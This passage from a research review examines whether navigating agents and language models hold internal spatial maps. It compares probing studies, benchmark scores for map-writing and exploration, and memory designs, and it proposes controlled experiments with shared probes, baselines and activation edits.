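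However, their agent doesn't have to remember what it saw of the partly hidden grid. The program keeps a list of every cell revealed so far, with its coordinates, and includes it in each prompt. The instructions tell the model not to reconstruct the map from the earlier dialogue.

This limits what we can conclude from the 96.3%. A linear probe read the state of 25 cells (free, blocked or not yet seen) from the activations at the prompt's last token, and it got every cell right in 72% of cases. The model had evidently gathered a scattered list into one place, although that would be in doubt if a probe on an untrained network scored as well, and Luo and colleagues report no such baseline. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, gave similar probe results, but the smaller one reached the goal in only 13% of episodes and the larger one in 58%, so a nearly complete decoded map is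 clearly not enough for good navigation.

Luo and colleagues also used linear probes to decode the length of the shortest known path from each cell to the goal, which isn't written in the prompt. For cells from which the agent would have to go around an obstacle, the probes predicted this length much better than the count of rows and columns to the goal, which ignores obstacles.

This is better evidence that the model computed a layout than a copy of the list would be. But the baseline is very weak, because these cells are defined as those where the simple count is wrong, always by at least two steps. A stronger baseline would train the same linear probe on the list of known cells and the goal's position, to see how much of the path length the probe could calculate by itself.

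Luo and colleagues trained another linear probe to rank the four possible moves by the distance that would remain after each. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one. In at most 1.8% of situations, the model chose the best move while the probe ranked a worse one first. Their main conclusion is that the models represent which moves are better but do not reliably act on that information.

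The probe, unlike the models, was trained on correct answers from 1,200 grids, so it may have learned to combine pieces of information that the models never combine. Either way, the information was available and the models often failed to act on it.

Pushing activations along the probe's directions had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues got better results with a second method, in which they compared pairs of prompts that differed in whether one cell was free or blocked, and learned how the activations changed as the values of the moves changed. When they steered the models with these changes, GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal on 64 of 100 test grids instead of 58, and the larger Qwen model on 68 instead of 59.

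These gains are modest, and the edits worked most consistently in late layers, where they may change the model's preference for a move rather than its representation of the grid. The results show that some information about the value of moves can guide behaviour, but they do not show that the decoded map guides it.

A test of memory would need information that the model can't simply look up. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) has a useful design, in which a model reads a list of moves and reports the resulting two-part state. One part is a running tally that doesn't depend on the order of the moves, so the model can read it straight off the list. The other part does depend on the order, so the model has to track it. A probe that found only the tally would show little more than that the activations reflect the prompt. In navigation, turns would make the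 final position depend on the order of the moves in the same way.

### The same position in different words

Changing how the prompt describes the grid is another way to distinguish an internal map from a trace of the prompt's wording. If activations encode the agent's position itself, they should do so whether the prompt gives coordinates or draws the grid. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by presenting an empty 5-by-5 grid in six formats. Two gave coordinates, as data fields or chess notation; two drew the grid with symbols or words; and two described it in prose.

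Martorell trained linear models to predict the positions of the agent and the goal from activations averaged over all prompt tokens. For each description, these models predicted positions in new data better than models trained on shuffled positions did. But a model trained on one description generally did much worse when tested on another. Even in the last layer, where transfer was best, it did not significantly beat the shuffled version.

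This doesn't rule out a shared format. Each linear model had 4,096 activations and at most 500 examples, and it fitted its training data perfectly. A model fitted that closely will rely on details of the wording whenever they improve the fit. A penalised probe trained on five descriptions and tested on the sixth would be more likely to detect a shared format, if one exists.

Martorell then looked for single units that behaved the same way with all six descriptions. No unit responded consistently to one location, as a place cell would. But of the network's roughly 131,000 units, 448 had activity that correlated with the agent's horizontal position, and 258 had activity that correlated with its vertical position. Both counts were well above those in a shuffled control. Martorell interprets these units as an abstract part of the model's representation of space.

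The units could also represent the next move. Martorell measured them just as the model began to write its decision, and the agent's position correlates with the move it needs. If goals are placed at random, an agent in the leftmost of five columns will have the goal to its right about four times out of five. A unit that becomes active when the model is about to write "right" would therefore correlate with horizontal position, whatever the wording of the prompt. Comparing only situations that require the same move would show whether the units still follow position.

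With all the position units set to zero, the model reached the goal in 62% of trials, compared with 59% when it was intact. Removing another 286 units, whose activity predicted whether the chosen move was a good one, lowered success only to 55%. Martorell concludes that the model can do the task using information tied to the particular wording. He could not test this directly because the units that predicted good moves for one description made up about 60% of the network, and without them the model could no longer write sensible answers.

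Martorell also acknowledges that many units found with only one description may just reflect the input text, since similar prompts produce similar activations. The same concern applies to the grid decoded from GPT-OSS-20B, which has been tested with only one way of writing it.

### Links instead of coordinates

A grid may also be the wrong thing to probe for. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) studied how 11 open models with up to about 70 billion parameters store relationships stated in a prompt. The tasks involved family trees, rankings and similar structures rather than places.

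In one experiment, one prompt described Alice's daughter Beth and Beth's daughter Carol, and another described Daisy, Eve and Fiona in the same way. The researchers replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve". The model then answered as though Eve had taken Beth's place as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. If the activations at "Eve" had stored "daughter of Daisy", the model should have continued to treat Daisy as Eve's mother.

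Qin and colleagues found that the models mostly stored relationships as separate links between pairs and combined them when a question required it, instead of placing everything in one coordinate system. Intervening on these links changed the models' answers in predictable ways.

If the same is true of described places, a language model could store the facts that the kitchen is north of the hall and the hall is east of the study without computing where the kitchen is relative to the study. These links would count as a map under the broad definition used here, but a probe for coordinates could easily miss them. The evidence for places is only indirect, because family trees have no distances or directions, and a model may treat a grid differently.

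### How the decoded maps compare with the blind agent's

The language models and the blind agent both contain decodable spatial information, which gives some support to the claim that both have maps. But the contents of the maps are almost opposite. The informative part of the blind agent's map is the layout of the house, while in the grids decoded by Arghal and colleagues, the positions of the agent and the goal are clearest and the walls least clear. Luo and colleagues recovered obstacles much better, but from a list their program had compiled.

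There is little evidence that small simulated agents and language models represent space in the same format. Nobody has compared the two kinds of network with the same probe, and Martorell's linear models did not transfer reliably even between two descriptions of the same grid in one network. Arghal and colleagues' linear and nonlinear probes gave different results, but the design of the linear probe could explain the difference.

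The blind agent and the language models differ more clearly in the evidence that they use their maps. Shortening the blind agent's memory made it navigate worse, and transplanting its memory into another agent helped that agent take shorter paths. The closest experiments on language models patched the tokens where the map was decoded and removed the units that track position, but neither has shown that navigation depends on those tokens or units.

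These studies can't explain why the models' activations contain spatial information, because none varied how the models were trained or how much they had to remember. Training a model to predict text generally favors retaining useful parts of the prompt, whether or not they are spatial.

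## Maps that language-model agents write down, and how well they navigate

Outside researchers could probe GPT-OSS-20B because its weights are public. The most capable models are available only through services that return text, so to find out whether one of them has a map, researchers must either ask it to write one or infer one from its behavior.

A map that a model writes out on request may differ from whatever guides its actions. Suppose an agent has read that the kitchen is north of the hall and the pantry is east of the kitchen. If asked for a map, it can reread the text and work out that the hall, kitchen and pantry belong at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). That doesn't show that it had coordinates a moment earlier, when it chose a door. Conversely, an agent that navigates by the links between rooms might make mistakes when converting them into coordinates.

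An agent's behaviour is a better guide to what it can do than the maps it writes down, but several mechanisms can produce the same moves. An agent that takes a good shortcut may have an internal map, or it may have reread its notes and worked out the direction on the spot. Consistent failure can be more informative, as with the taxi-route models whose directions implied an incoherent street map. Written maps and behaviour can show whether the whole agent, including its prompt and notes, has the spatial information and acts on it, but neither can locate a map in the model's activations.

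### An early baseline

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) answers the question in its title with "Not yet." Wijmans was also the lead author of the blind-agent study. The paper's benchmark, SPACE, shows a model a video walkthrough of an environment, or a series of text grids if the model can't process images. The model then estimates directions and distances between landmarks, picks the right map from four sketches, retraces the route and looks for a shortcut not used in the walkthrough.

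On key tasks of this kind, the multimodal models of the time (which handle both images and text) did little better than guessing, even when they saw the environment from above. The strongest models did much better on some small tests of attention and spatial memory, especially when the tests were presented as text. Part of the problem may therefore have been reading the images rather than relating one place to another.

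### Exploring rooms without a task

SPACE gives models a walkthrough that someone else has chosen, but in *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models from late 2025 had to collect their own information, much as the blind agent did. Each scene has three connected rooms, laid out on grids of 6 by 6 cells, with four objects in each room. The model is told how many rooms there are and what the objects are called, but not where anything is.

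The agent can turn, go to an object it can see, or observe what lies within a 90-degree view. It has up to 20 steps and decides when to stop. In the text version, it might read that a chair is "front-left and near", where "near" means within two cells. In the other version, it sees a picture.

The model has no goal except to learn the layout. Afterwards it answers questions, such as where one object is relative to another or what it would see from a given spot. For comparison, each model also answered questions after reading a log of observations collected by a simple scripted explorer. These are the average scores, in per cent:

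| Model | Text, explored itself | Text, given a log | Images, explored itself | Images, given a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5 | 86.5 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 90.4 | 46.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 29.6 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 36.8 | 45.6 | 21.3 | 24.9 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 30.6 | 37.4 | – | – |
| GLM-4.6V | 16.8 | 23.4 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| People | 86.7 | – | 96.4 | – |

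Only three people took part, so their scores are rough. Still, they did better with pictures than with text, while every model tested on both did worse with pictures.

All the models scored higher with the log. In the text version, this is partly because the script that produced the log chose its views to remove every ambiguity. But GPT-5.2 also scored 83.9% with the log of a simpler script that took about nine steps, compared with 72.0% after its own exploration, which took 11.4 steps. GPT-5.2 was weak at choosing where to look. It tended to go through each new door as soon as it saw one, leaving rooms half explored, whereas Gemini 3 Pro usually looked around a room before moving on.

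Zhang and colleagues report that the gap widens with more rooms. It did for GPT-5.2 in both the text and picture versions, and for Gemini 3 Pro in the picture version. In the text version, Gemini's gap shrank from 6.1 points with two rooms to 3.5 with four.

### Scoring the written maps

At every step, the researchers also asked the model to write a map of everything it had seen so far, with each object's coordinates and the direction it faced. The final map's score is the average of three parts: the objects' positions, the directions between pairs of objects, and the way each object faces. The score for positions is

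$$\frac{K}{N}\,e^{-\mathrm{RMSE}/L}$$

where $K$ is the number of objects on the map, $N$ is the number in the scene, RMSE is the typical error in position, and $L$ is the objects' typical distance from the map's origin. A model that lists 9 of 12 objects with a typical error of 2 cells, in a scene where $L$ is 8, scores $0.75 \times e^{-0.25}$, or 58%.

| Score (%) | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
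|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final map overall | 80.0 | 81.4 | 32.2 | 52.1 |
| Positions on the final map | 75.1 | 75.5 | 42.0 | 62.5 |
| Facing on the final map | 91.0 | 92.5 | 20.2 | 32.2 |
| Positions when first seen | 86.8 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 68.5 |
| Positions no worse than one step earlier | 67.6 | 67.7 | 56.4 | 62.0 |

With pictures, the models could barely tell which way objects faced, since guessing among four directions would get 25% right.

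Zhang and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the models' beliefs are unstable, with correct positions later overwritten by wrong ones. The maps did often change for the worse, but the researchers ran the models at a setting that makes their output vary between attempts. If a model added a small random error each time it wrote down a position, about half of the changes would be for the worse, even if the information it relied on had not degraded. Asking for the map several times at the same step would show how much of the instability comes from random variation in writing it down.

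### Does the model use the map it writes?

When Zhang and colleagues gave the two best models the true map, the models' scores rose to about 95% in both versions, so the models can use a good map. They did slightly worse when they had to write their own map before answering than when they answered directly.

The researchers take this to mean that a model's internal belief is richer than the map it writes. That is possible, but the model also has all its observations in the prompt. It can work out where the lamp is relative to the desk from the few observations that mention them, ignoring the other ten objects. Direct answers could therefore be more accurate than the written map even if the model had no complete internal map.

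Answers tended to be better when the written map was better. The correlations were 0.42 and 0.47 in text and 0.57 and 0.65 with pictures, so map quality accounts for between 17% and 42% of the variation in scores. Zhang and colleagues treat the written map as a diagnostic signal and warn that the correlation doesn't establish causation. Poor exploration alone could produce it, because a model that never entered one of the rooms will draw a worse map and give worse answers.

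### Moving the furniture

In another test, the researchers moved or turned four objects after the model had explored, then had it explore again to find the changes. They wanted to know whether errors in the new map leaned towards the old one, which they call belief inertia. For an object that was turned, they simply checked whether the model still gave its old direction. For an object that was moved, they calculated

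$$s = \cos\theta \cdot e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle, measured at the object's true new position, between the directions to the model's old and new estimates. The distance between the two estimates is $d$, and $\sigma$ is the model's usual error on objects that did not move. Suppose a chair moves from 0 to 4 metres along a wall and $\sigma$ is 2 metres. A model that now puts the chair at 1 metre scores 0.88, because its estimate has barely moved. A model that puts it at 5 metres scores −0.04.

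| Result (%) | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for spotting moved objects | 98.4 | 98.8 | 68.0 | 82.5 |
| Score for spotting turned objects | 97.9 | 98.7 | 14.3 | 23.9 |
| Inertia in position | 12.5 | 5.7 | 34.7 | 14.4 |
| Inertia in facing | 5.5 | 7.9 | 68.9 | 51.1 |

A simpler explanation for the high inertia figures for facing than a failure to revise is that the models couldn't detect the change, since they were already close to chance at judging which way objects faced in pictures. In text, where the new direction was easy to read, both models nearly always updated the map. GPT-5.2's inertia for positions is better evidence of a failure to revise, because the model could locate objects in pictures fairly well.

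### The same model with a different memory

How a program stores an agent's observations can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Thinking on Maps*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models explore small street maps from 15 cities, seeing only a 5-by-5 patch of a 20-by-20 grid at a time. The models then answered 24 multiple-choice questions per city about directions, distances, routes and the like. These are the total scores from December 2025, in per cent:

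| Memory | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4.5 | Qwen-3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conversation history | 43.9 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 61.1 | 43.6 |
| Ordered list of places and routes | 77.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 62.2 | 55.8 |
| Graph of connections | 49.4 | 76.7 | 57.5 | 51.9 | 41.7 |
| Map with positions | 59.2 | 72.2 | 57.5 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

The list gave the best result for every model, and for three of the five models the map did worse than the plain history. The list had an advantage because it recorded everything visible at each place and the exact route between places. The agents always moved by the shortest road, so the models could answer some questions about the shortest route by looking it up in the list. The map helped with routes, raising GPT-5.2's score from 50% to 93%, but it was much worse than the list for estimating distances.

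GPT-5.2 gained 34 points without any change to its weights. A poor navigation score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't represent space, and a good score may depend heavily on the notes.

Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *MNIST-PRO*, tested newer models in September 2026 on a task with no rooms at all. An image of one or two handwritten digits is hidden except for a small window, which the model moves around until it is ready to name them. Doing this well means fitting together views from different places, as in mapping a house. The table gives the percentage of two-digit images that each model read correctly:

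| Model | Whole image visible | All past views kept | Same views pasted together | Only written notes kept | Written grid map kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 | 22 | 41 | 6 | 28 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89 | 15 | 42 | 18 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91 | 13 | 36 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third columns of scores. The model has the same views in both, but in the third a program has combined them correctly into one picture. The combined picture more than doubled Claude Fable 5's score, so the model had collected useful evidence but had not assembled it. GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing, probably because it usually stopped after seeing about a third of the digits' strokes. At its highest reasoning setting it explored for longer, and the combined picture raised its score from 29% to 59%.

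The experiment also gives direct evidence that a model's actions can contradict its stated map. Toh and colleagues checked 1,600 runs and often found a model writing that it was exploring a new area while its move took it back to an old one. But the written map did affect where models went. In the two-digit task, Gemini 3.7 Flash returned to a place it had already seen on 45.1% of its moves when it kept free-form notes, but on only 13.6% when it kept a grid map, which had to give coordinates. A written map can therefore help guide a model even if it didn't reflect an internal map when the model wrote it.

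When Gemini 3.7 Flash could write and run code, it wrote programs, without being told to, that stitched the views together into a picture. It read 63% of the two-digit images correctly. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same model family as Sol, also found a way to build such a picture and saved the method for later, but used it in only about 2% of episodes.

### How quickly scores go out of date

Results from late 2025 may be a poor guide to current models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals the player has to discover. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score when it was released in March 2026 was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

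ARC-AGI-3 tests interactive problem solving, not maps, so the rise doesn't show that models now build better maps. But it is a reason not to assume that the weaknesses found in *Theory of Space* persist. The difference between Astra's two scores also fits the experiments on memory, since the model was the same both times.

Some evidence on recent models concerns maps. In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) had 11 models steer a robot through 16 simulated buildings and choose the safest room for an evacuation. The models included Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced at the end of September 2026. The researchers ran the newest models with little or no reasoning to save money, so these results may understate what the models can do.

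Like the blind agent, each model received its position and heading at every step. In one condition, a program stored the model's map and returned it at each step. In the other, the model had its past images and answers in its context and had to write the whole map again whenever the researchers asked.

| Model | Rooms entered, stored map | Rooms entered, no stored map | Seen objects on final map, stored map | Seen objects on final map, no stored map |
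|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% | 100% | 90% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 95% | 77% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70% | 93% | 64% | 59% |

Gemini 4 Argon did nearly as well without the stored map. The other two models recorded a larger share of what they saw when they had one, but they also stopped exploring sooner. GPT-6 Sol saw 59% of the objects with a stored map and 76% without one, so its final map covered fewer of the building's objects with a stored map (roughly 38%) than without (roughly 45%).

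A good written map didn't guarantee well-founded decisions. Gemini 4 Argon had the best maps but the least accurate explanations, with about 60% of its checkable claims correct when it had a stored map. La Malfa and colleagues also took the room a model had chosen and swapped its name with another room's, without changing the objects or doors. The three newest models then switched to the room that now had the first room's name in 22% of runs on average, compared with 5% when the researchers just repeated the question. Of the 11 models, only Gemini 4 Argon showed no such effect. The others seem to have relied partly on what a room called "kitchen" is usually like, not only on the map.

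### Maps kept in external files

In *Spatial Memory by Agents, for Agents* (October 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues had one AI system design the memory that another would use. A coding agent had 24 hours to write a program that turns a robot's recorded images, depth readings and positions into a searchable memory, and it could test its designs on practice questions. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on new recordings.

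They tried the best design by GPT-6 Astra in a simulated house that a robot had already surveyed. The same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, controlled the robot in every condition, and only the memory changed:

| Memory | Reached the target | Answered questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Search over saved images | 6.7% | 31.7% |
| ReMEmbR, an earlier memory system | 10.0% | 36.7% |
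| Designed by GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 33.3% |

The new memory was much better for navigation because it stores where each object is, while ReMEmbR stores captions with the robot's position when it saw something. A robot that returns to where it saw a sofa may still be across the room from the sofa. The new memory was no better for questions such as how many tables the house contains, which require a complete count more than a destination.

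The percentages come from 20 navigation tasks in one house, each run three times, so 58.3% means 35 successes out of 60. The controller also received its exact position and a map of obstacles in every condition. With ReMEmbR it still failed nine times out of ten, so this information was not enough without the target's location.

### Does such an agent still need a map in its activations?

An agent that writes its map to a file has little need for a lasting internal one. The file stores the layout between steps, and the controller can look up a sofa's coordinates whenever it needs them. Looking up a file is also simpler than building a map, so Wijmans and colleagues' conjecture also suggests that the agent has little need to build one. A strong navigation score from such an agent is poor evidence of an internal map, because the file may explain the score.

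The controller still has to relate what it retrieves to its surroundings. If the file puts the sofa at (3, 2) and the robot is at (3, 5) facing east, some part of the system must work out that the sofa is to the robot's right. The model may compute this briefly in its activations, write it out as text or leave it to other software. Wang and colleagues didn't probe the controller, so we can't tell from their results which of these happens. They did find that matching the memory to the current view was a weak point. In 20 of the 25 failed navigation runs, the robot announced too early that it had found its target.

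## Experiments that would show whether the results carry over

No published study has tested a small navigating agent and a large model in the same environments with the same probe and baselines. Researchers could do most of this work with existing methods. They would need to design the study carefully, because nearly every result so far depends on choices that other teams made differently.

### Why the published scores don't line up

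One way to put probe scores on a common scale is to measure how far the trained network gets from the baseline towards a perfect score:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{100\% - \text{baseline}}$$

| Result | Score | Untrained baseline | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind agent, overlap (IoU) | 32.5% | 12.5% | 23% |
| Agent with a depth camera, overlap (IoU) | 40.1% | 42.9% | −5% |
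| Agent with a depth camera, balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, cell accuracy | 75.7% | Not reported | Unknown |

Both rows for the depth camera come from the same agent, so even the adjusted score depends heavily on the measure.

We can't tell how much of the score that Arghal and colleagues report for GPT-OSS-20B is due to training until someone runs the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. If the untrained copy scored 30%, training would have closed 65% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, but only 19% if the copy scored 70%. The higher baseline is quite possible, since a rule that ignores the model entirely could get about 72% on a typical maze.

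The blind agent can't detect walls it never came near, so a perfect score is also the wrong upper limit for it. A better limit is the score the same decoder gets from the full record of the agent's positions and moves. If that score were 50%, the agent's memory would have closed 53% of the gap between the baseline and the limit, instead of 23%.

The choice of probe matters as much as the choice of baseline. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) tested two probes on the memory of FloWM, a network that predicts video of a room with sliding coloured blocks. FloWM stores what it has seen in a top-down grid of features. It received 70 frames, then ran for another 70 steps without any, and the probes were used to predict the exact cell of each block. For blocks outside the camera's view, a probe that read the whole grid located 89% correctly, while a linear probe that read one cell at a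 time located 66%. For blocks in view, the two probes' scores were within one percentage point of each other.

The larger probe had 7.06 million parameters for each block colour, more than half as many as FloWM, and the smaller one had 1,282. McMillen and Yilmaz conclude that the larger probe itself computes part of the hidden blocks' positions. They can't tell whether its size or its wider view of the grid is responsible. The same concern applies to the blind agent's floor plans, because the first two layers of the decoder alone contain about 3.9 million weights, compared with about 5.6 million in the whole agent.

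No adjustment can correct for how much more GPT-OSS-20B could observe than the blind agent.

### One family of buildings

A program could generate thousands of floor plans on a 15-by-15 grid, each with several rooms and more than one route between most places. Each floor plan would appear in training or testing, not both. The agent would receive its position and heading at every step, as the blind agent did. Unlike the blind agent, it would receive the goal only once, so that researchers could later edit its memory of the goal.

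An experiment could present the same information to networks as movement signals, images or text, so that no network would do better just because it had more information. A position, for example, could be two numbers, a dot on an otherwise blank picture, or a sentence.

The experiment would vary network size and vision separately. The networks would have 5, 50 or 500 million parameters, and all would be recurrent, so they could retain old observations only in their hidden state. Near-blind networks would detect a wall only when a move failed, while sighted ones would also receive the contents of cells up to five steps ahead.

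The last variable is training, which needs three versions because an objective usually changes the paths a network learns from as well:

- Reward-trained networks learn to reach goals.
- Goal-path predictors learn to predict the next move and observation on paths recorded while the reward-trained networks were learning.
- Random-walk predictors learn the same predictions on random walks.

Reward-trained networks and goal-path predictors have the same experience, so comparing them tests the effect of the objective. Comparing the two kinds of predictor, which share an objective, tests the effect of experience. Baumgartner and colleagues changed both the objective and the experience at once in their GPT-2 models, so we can't separate the two effects in their results.

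There is already evidence that experience alone can affect a learned representation. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) kept the predictive model and its objective fixed, changed only how often an agent explored or sought rewards, and found that the geometry of the representation changed. Training the model on the paths of real mice gave a similar result. Paths from mice that explored widely produced a more orderly spatial layout than paths from mice driven by rewards.

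With five random seeds per condition, the main part of the study needs

$$3 \text{ sizes} \times 2 \text{ ranges of sight} \times 3 \text{ kinds of training} \times 5 \text{ seeds} = 90 \text{ runs}$$

using movement signals. Repeating only the middle size with images and with text adds 60 runs, for a total of 150. Testing every format at every size would take 270.

With five seeds per condition, if probe scores had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, the difference between two conditions would have a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. That is enough to detect an effect like the blind agent's 20-point advantage over an untrained network, but not one of only a few points. Averages across several conditions would be more precise.

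### The same probes and baselines throughout

Researchers would first move every network along the same scripted paths, so that each had the same evidence about the building. They would then repeat the test on paths the networks chose themselves, in case the scripted paths caused unusual activations.

The probes would predict whether each cell is free, which rooms connect and where the goal is. Each target needs an allocentric and an egocentric version, because a linear probe can miss a map whose coordinates differ from the target's.

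Experiments should report separate scores for places the agent senses now, places it sensed earlier and places it has never sensed. Places sensed earlier give the best test of memory. The split matters because the scores can differ. With the larger probe, FloWM scored 8 points higher on blocks in view than on blocks out of view, even though it was receiving no frames. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute this to FloWM writing its own predicted frames back into the visible part of its memory. A language model could show a similar effect, since anything it writes about a door becomes part of its context.

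Researchers would use the same two probes on every network, a linear one with a separate output for each cell and one with a small hidden layer. Larger networks have more activations, so their probes would have more weights. To prevent this, researchers could first compress every network's activations to the same number of principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. A map might lie in directions that vary little, so they would also need to run the probes on the uncompressed activations.

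Each probe score then needs four comparisons:

| Probe's input | What its score measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the current building | General knowledge of how buildings look |
| The latest observation | What the agent could know without memory |
| Activations of an untrained network | What random weights preserve |
| Every observation so far | How much a perfect memory would allow |

A trained network's score on places out of view should exceed the first three and approach the fourth.

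New buildings from the same generator may be too easy a test. FloWM's memory has built-in shifts for blocks that stand still or move one cell per step along the grid. In a test set with mixed speeds, the larger probe found 73% of the out-of-view blocks that moved in these ways, but only about 4% of those that moved diagonally or faster. The equivalent here would be to train agents on buildings with short corridors and test them on buildings with long loops, where they must recognise that they have returned to a familiar place.

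### Blocking a corridor that is still open

Suppose an agent has explored a building in which the north corridor leads to the goal in 8 steps and the south corridor in 12. It is back at the fork and can see into neither. Researchers edit its activations until the probe decodes a different map, then let it continue:

| Edit to the decoded map | Expected route |
|---|---|
| None | North |
| Block the north corridor | South |
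| Block the south corridor | North |
| Block a corridor in another wing | North |
| Move the goal to the east wing | East |
| Random edit of equal size | North |

If an agent takes the south corridor only after the matching edit to its internal map, it is probably using the map. Random-walk predictors don't head for goals, so the test for them is whether they predict a failed move where the edited map has a wall.

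The random edit is the easiest control to pass, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions usually has little effect on anything the network uses. The edit to another wing is stricter because it also changes a wall, but one that doesn't affect this route. If 70 of 100 agents went south after the north corridor was blocked in their maps, and 15 of 100 did after an irrelevant edit of equal size, the relevant edit would have raised the share going south by about 55 percentage points more than the irrelevant one.

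In another good control, Arghal and colleagues patched activations between grids where the best move should have stayed the same, and the model's move didn't change in any of 144 attempts. This control guards against mistaking general damage from patching for evidence of a map.

Researchers should also patch in memories from runs where the north corridor really was closed, since an edit along a probe's direction can produce activations that never occur naturally. They should check that the method can change something the network is known to use, such as its last move, before counting a failed edit as evidence against a map.

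### Extra conditions for language-model agents

Pretrained language models could take the text version of the test, but they would first have to navigate competently. Arghal and colleagues tested models on a grid hidden by fog, where cells within a radius of three became permanently visible unless walls blocked the view. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its steps and moved towards known dead ends. Neither more reasoning nor keeping its earlier reasoning in the conversation helped. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, also backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends.

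Newer models may navigate better. If they don't, researchers could train them on the task before looking for a map, because they would learn very little from failing to find one in an agent that can't navigate.

A test of internal maps also has to remove outside aids, including any map in the prompt. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) tested nine models on partly hidden text grids and banned code and external tools. But each prompt contained the current and previous states of the map, so the models didn't need to remember the layout themselves.

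Deleting old observations from the prompt removes too much, because it also deletes the activations computed from them. The model would then have no memory and would inevitably fail.

A better method is to place a neutral marker after each observation and later block attention to the observations but not to the markers. The model could then use only what it had already stored in the markers' activations. Ordinary training doesn't require a model to store a layout there, so researchers should also test the model after some training with the block in place.

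The other conditions forbid written reasoning and supply an external map that is either correct or corrupted. Together they give

$$2 \text{ (observations)} \times 2 \text{ (reasoning)} \times 3 \text{ (no map, correct map, corrupted map)} = 12 \text{ conditions}$$

With 100 buildings in each, that is 1,200 episodes per model.

The corrupted map might show a wall where the agent has already walked through a door. If the agent then avoids the door, it is relying on the external map. If it uses the door anyway, it remembers the door some other way. With the old observations blocked and written reasoning forbidden, that memory is most likely in the activations at the markers.

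Removing history can also change how much an agent explores. In Toh and colleagues' simpler digit task, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made 3.5 moves and uncovered 57.7% of the strokes when it kept every past view, but made 6.2 moves and uncovered 71.7% when it kept only a written grid map. All 12 conditions should therefore begin with the same recorded exploration, so that no condition scores better because the agent saw more.

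### Comparing representations between models

Separate probes can show that two networks contain the same information, but not that they store it in the same format. The three main tests for a shared format all require both networks to process the same walks, which is another reason to use one family of buildings.

**Similarity measures** such as CKA compare which moments two networks represent as alike. CKA scores usually run from 0 to 1, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* explains that they can be badly inflated when a network has more activations than there are samples.

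Suppose researchers compare the blind agent's 3,072 activations with GPT-OSS-20B's 2,880 at 1,000 moments. If both sets were independent random numbers with equal variance, the expected score would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{3072 \times 2880}{(1000 + 3072)(1000 + 2880)}} \approx 0.75$$

even though the networks would have nothing in common. With 100,000 moments it would be 0.03. The overlap between each moment's ten nearest neighbours would be only about 1% with 1,000 moments.

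Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions than there are activations, so the inflation is usually smaller. Shi and colleagues tie the inflation to this effective number of directions. They compressed every model to 128 principal components and found that width didn't explain the trend in similarity they were studying.

They also found a problem with choosing the best-matching pair of layers. In their comparisons with BLOOMZ, a family of language models in several sizes, 112 of the 136 best matches were in the last tenth of the network. Spatial information has often been easiest to decode in the middle layers, so a search for the best match could miss it entirely. Choosing the layers before making the comparison avoids this.

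Even a well-calibrated similarity score can reflect shared inputs rather than shared maps. The comparison should therefore use moments when the current observations are identical but the buildings have different layouts, so that any similarity has to come from memory.

High overall similarity between networks also doesn't show what they share. According to *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026), many of these measures effectively compare what the best linear probes could decode from each network. They average over many possible probes, but decoding a map takes only a few.

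**Stitching** connects part of one network to part of another through a small trained layer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes two ways to train this layer. Direct matching trains the layer's output to resemble the receiving network's own activations. Task-loss matching trains the layer only to make the combined network perform well.

Results from task-loss matching are easier to misread. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (*Model Stitching*, 2023) got high accuracy in small image-recognition networks when they stitched a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another. They suspect the stitch found a different representation that happened to work, not the one the receiving network normally uses. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) adds that a successful stitch can ignore natural variation in the receiving network's activations.

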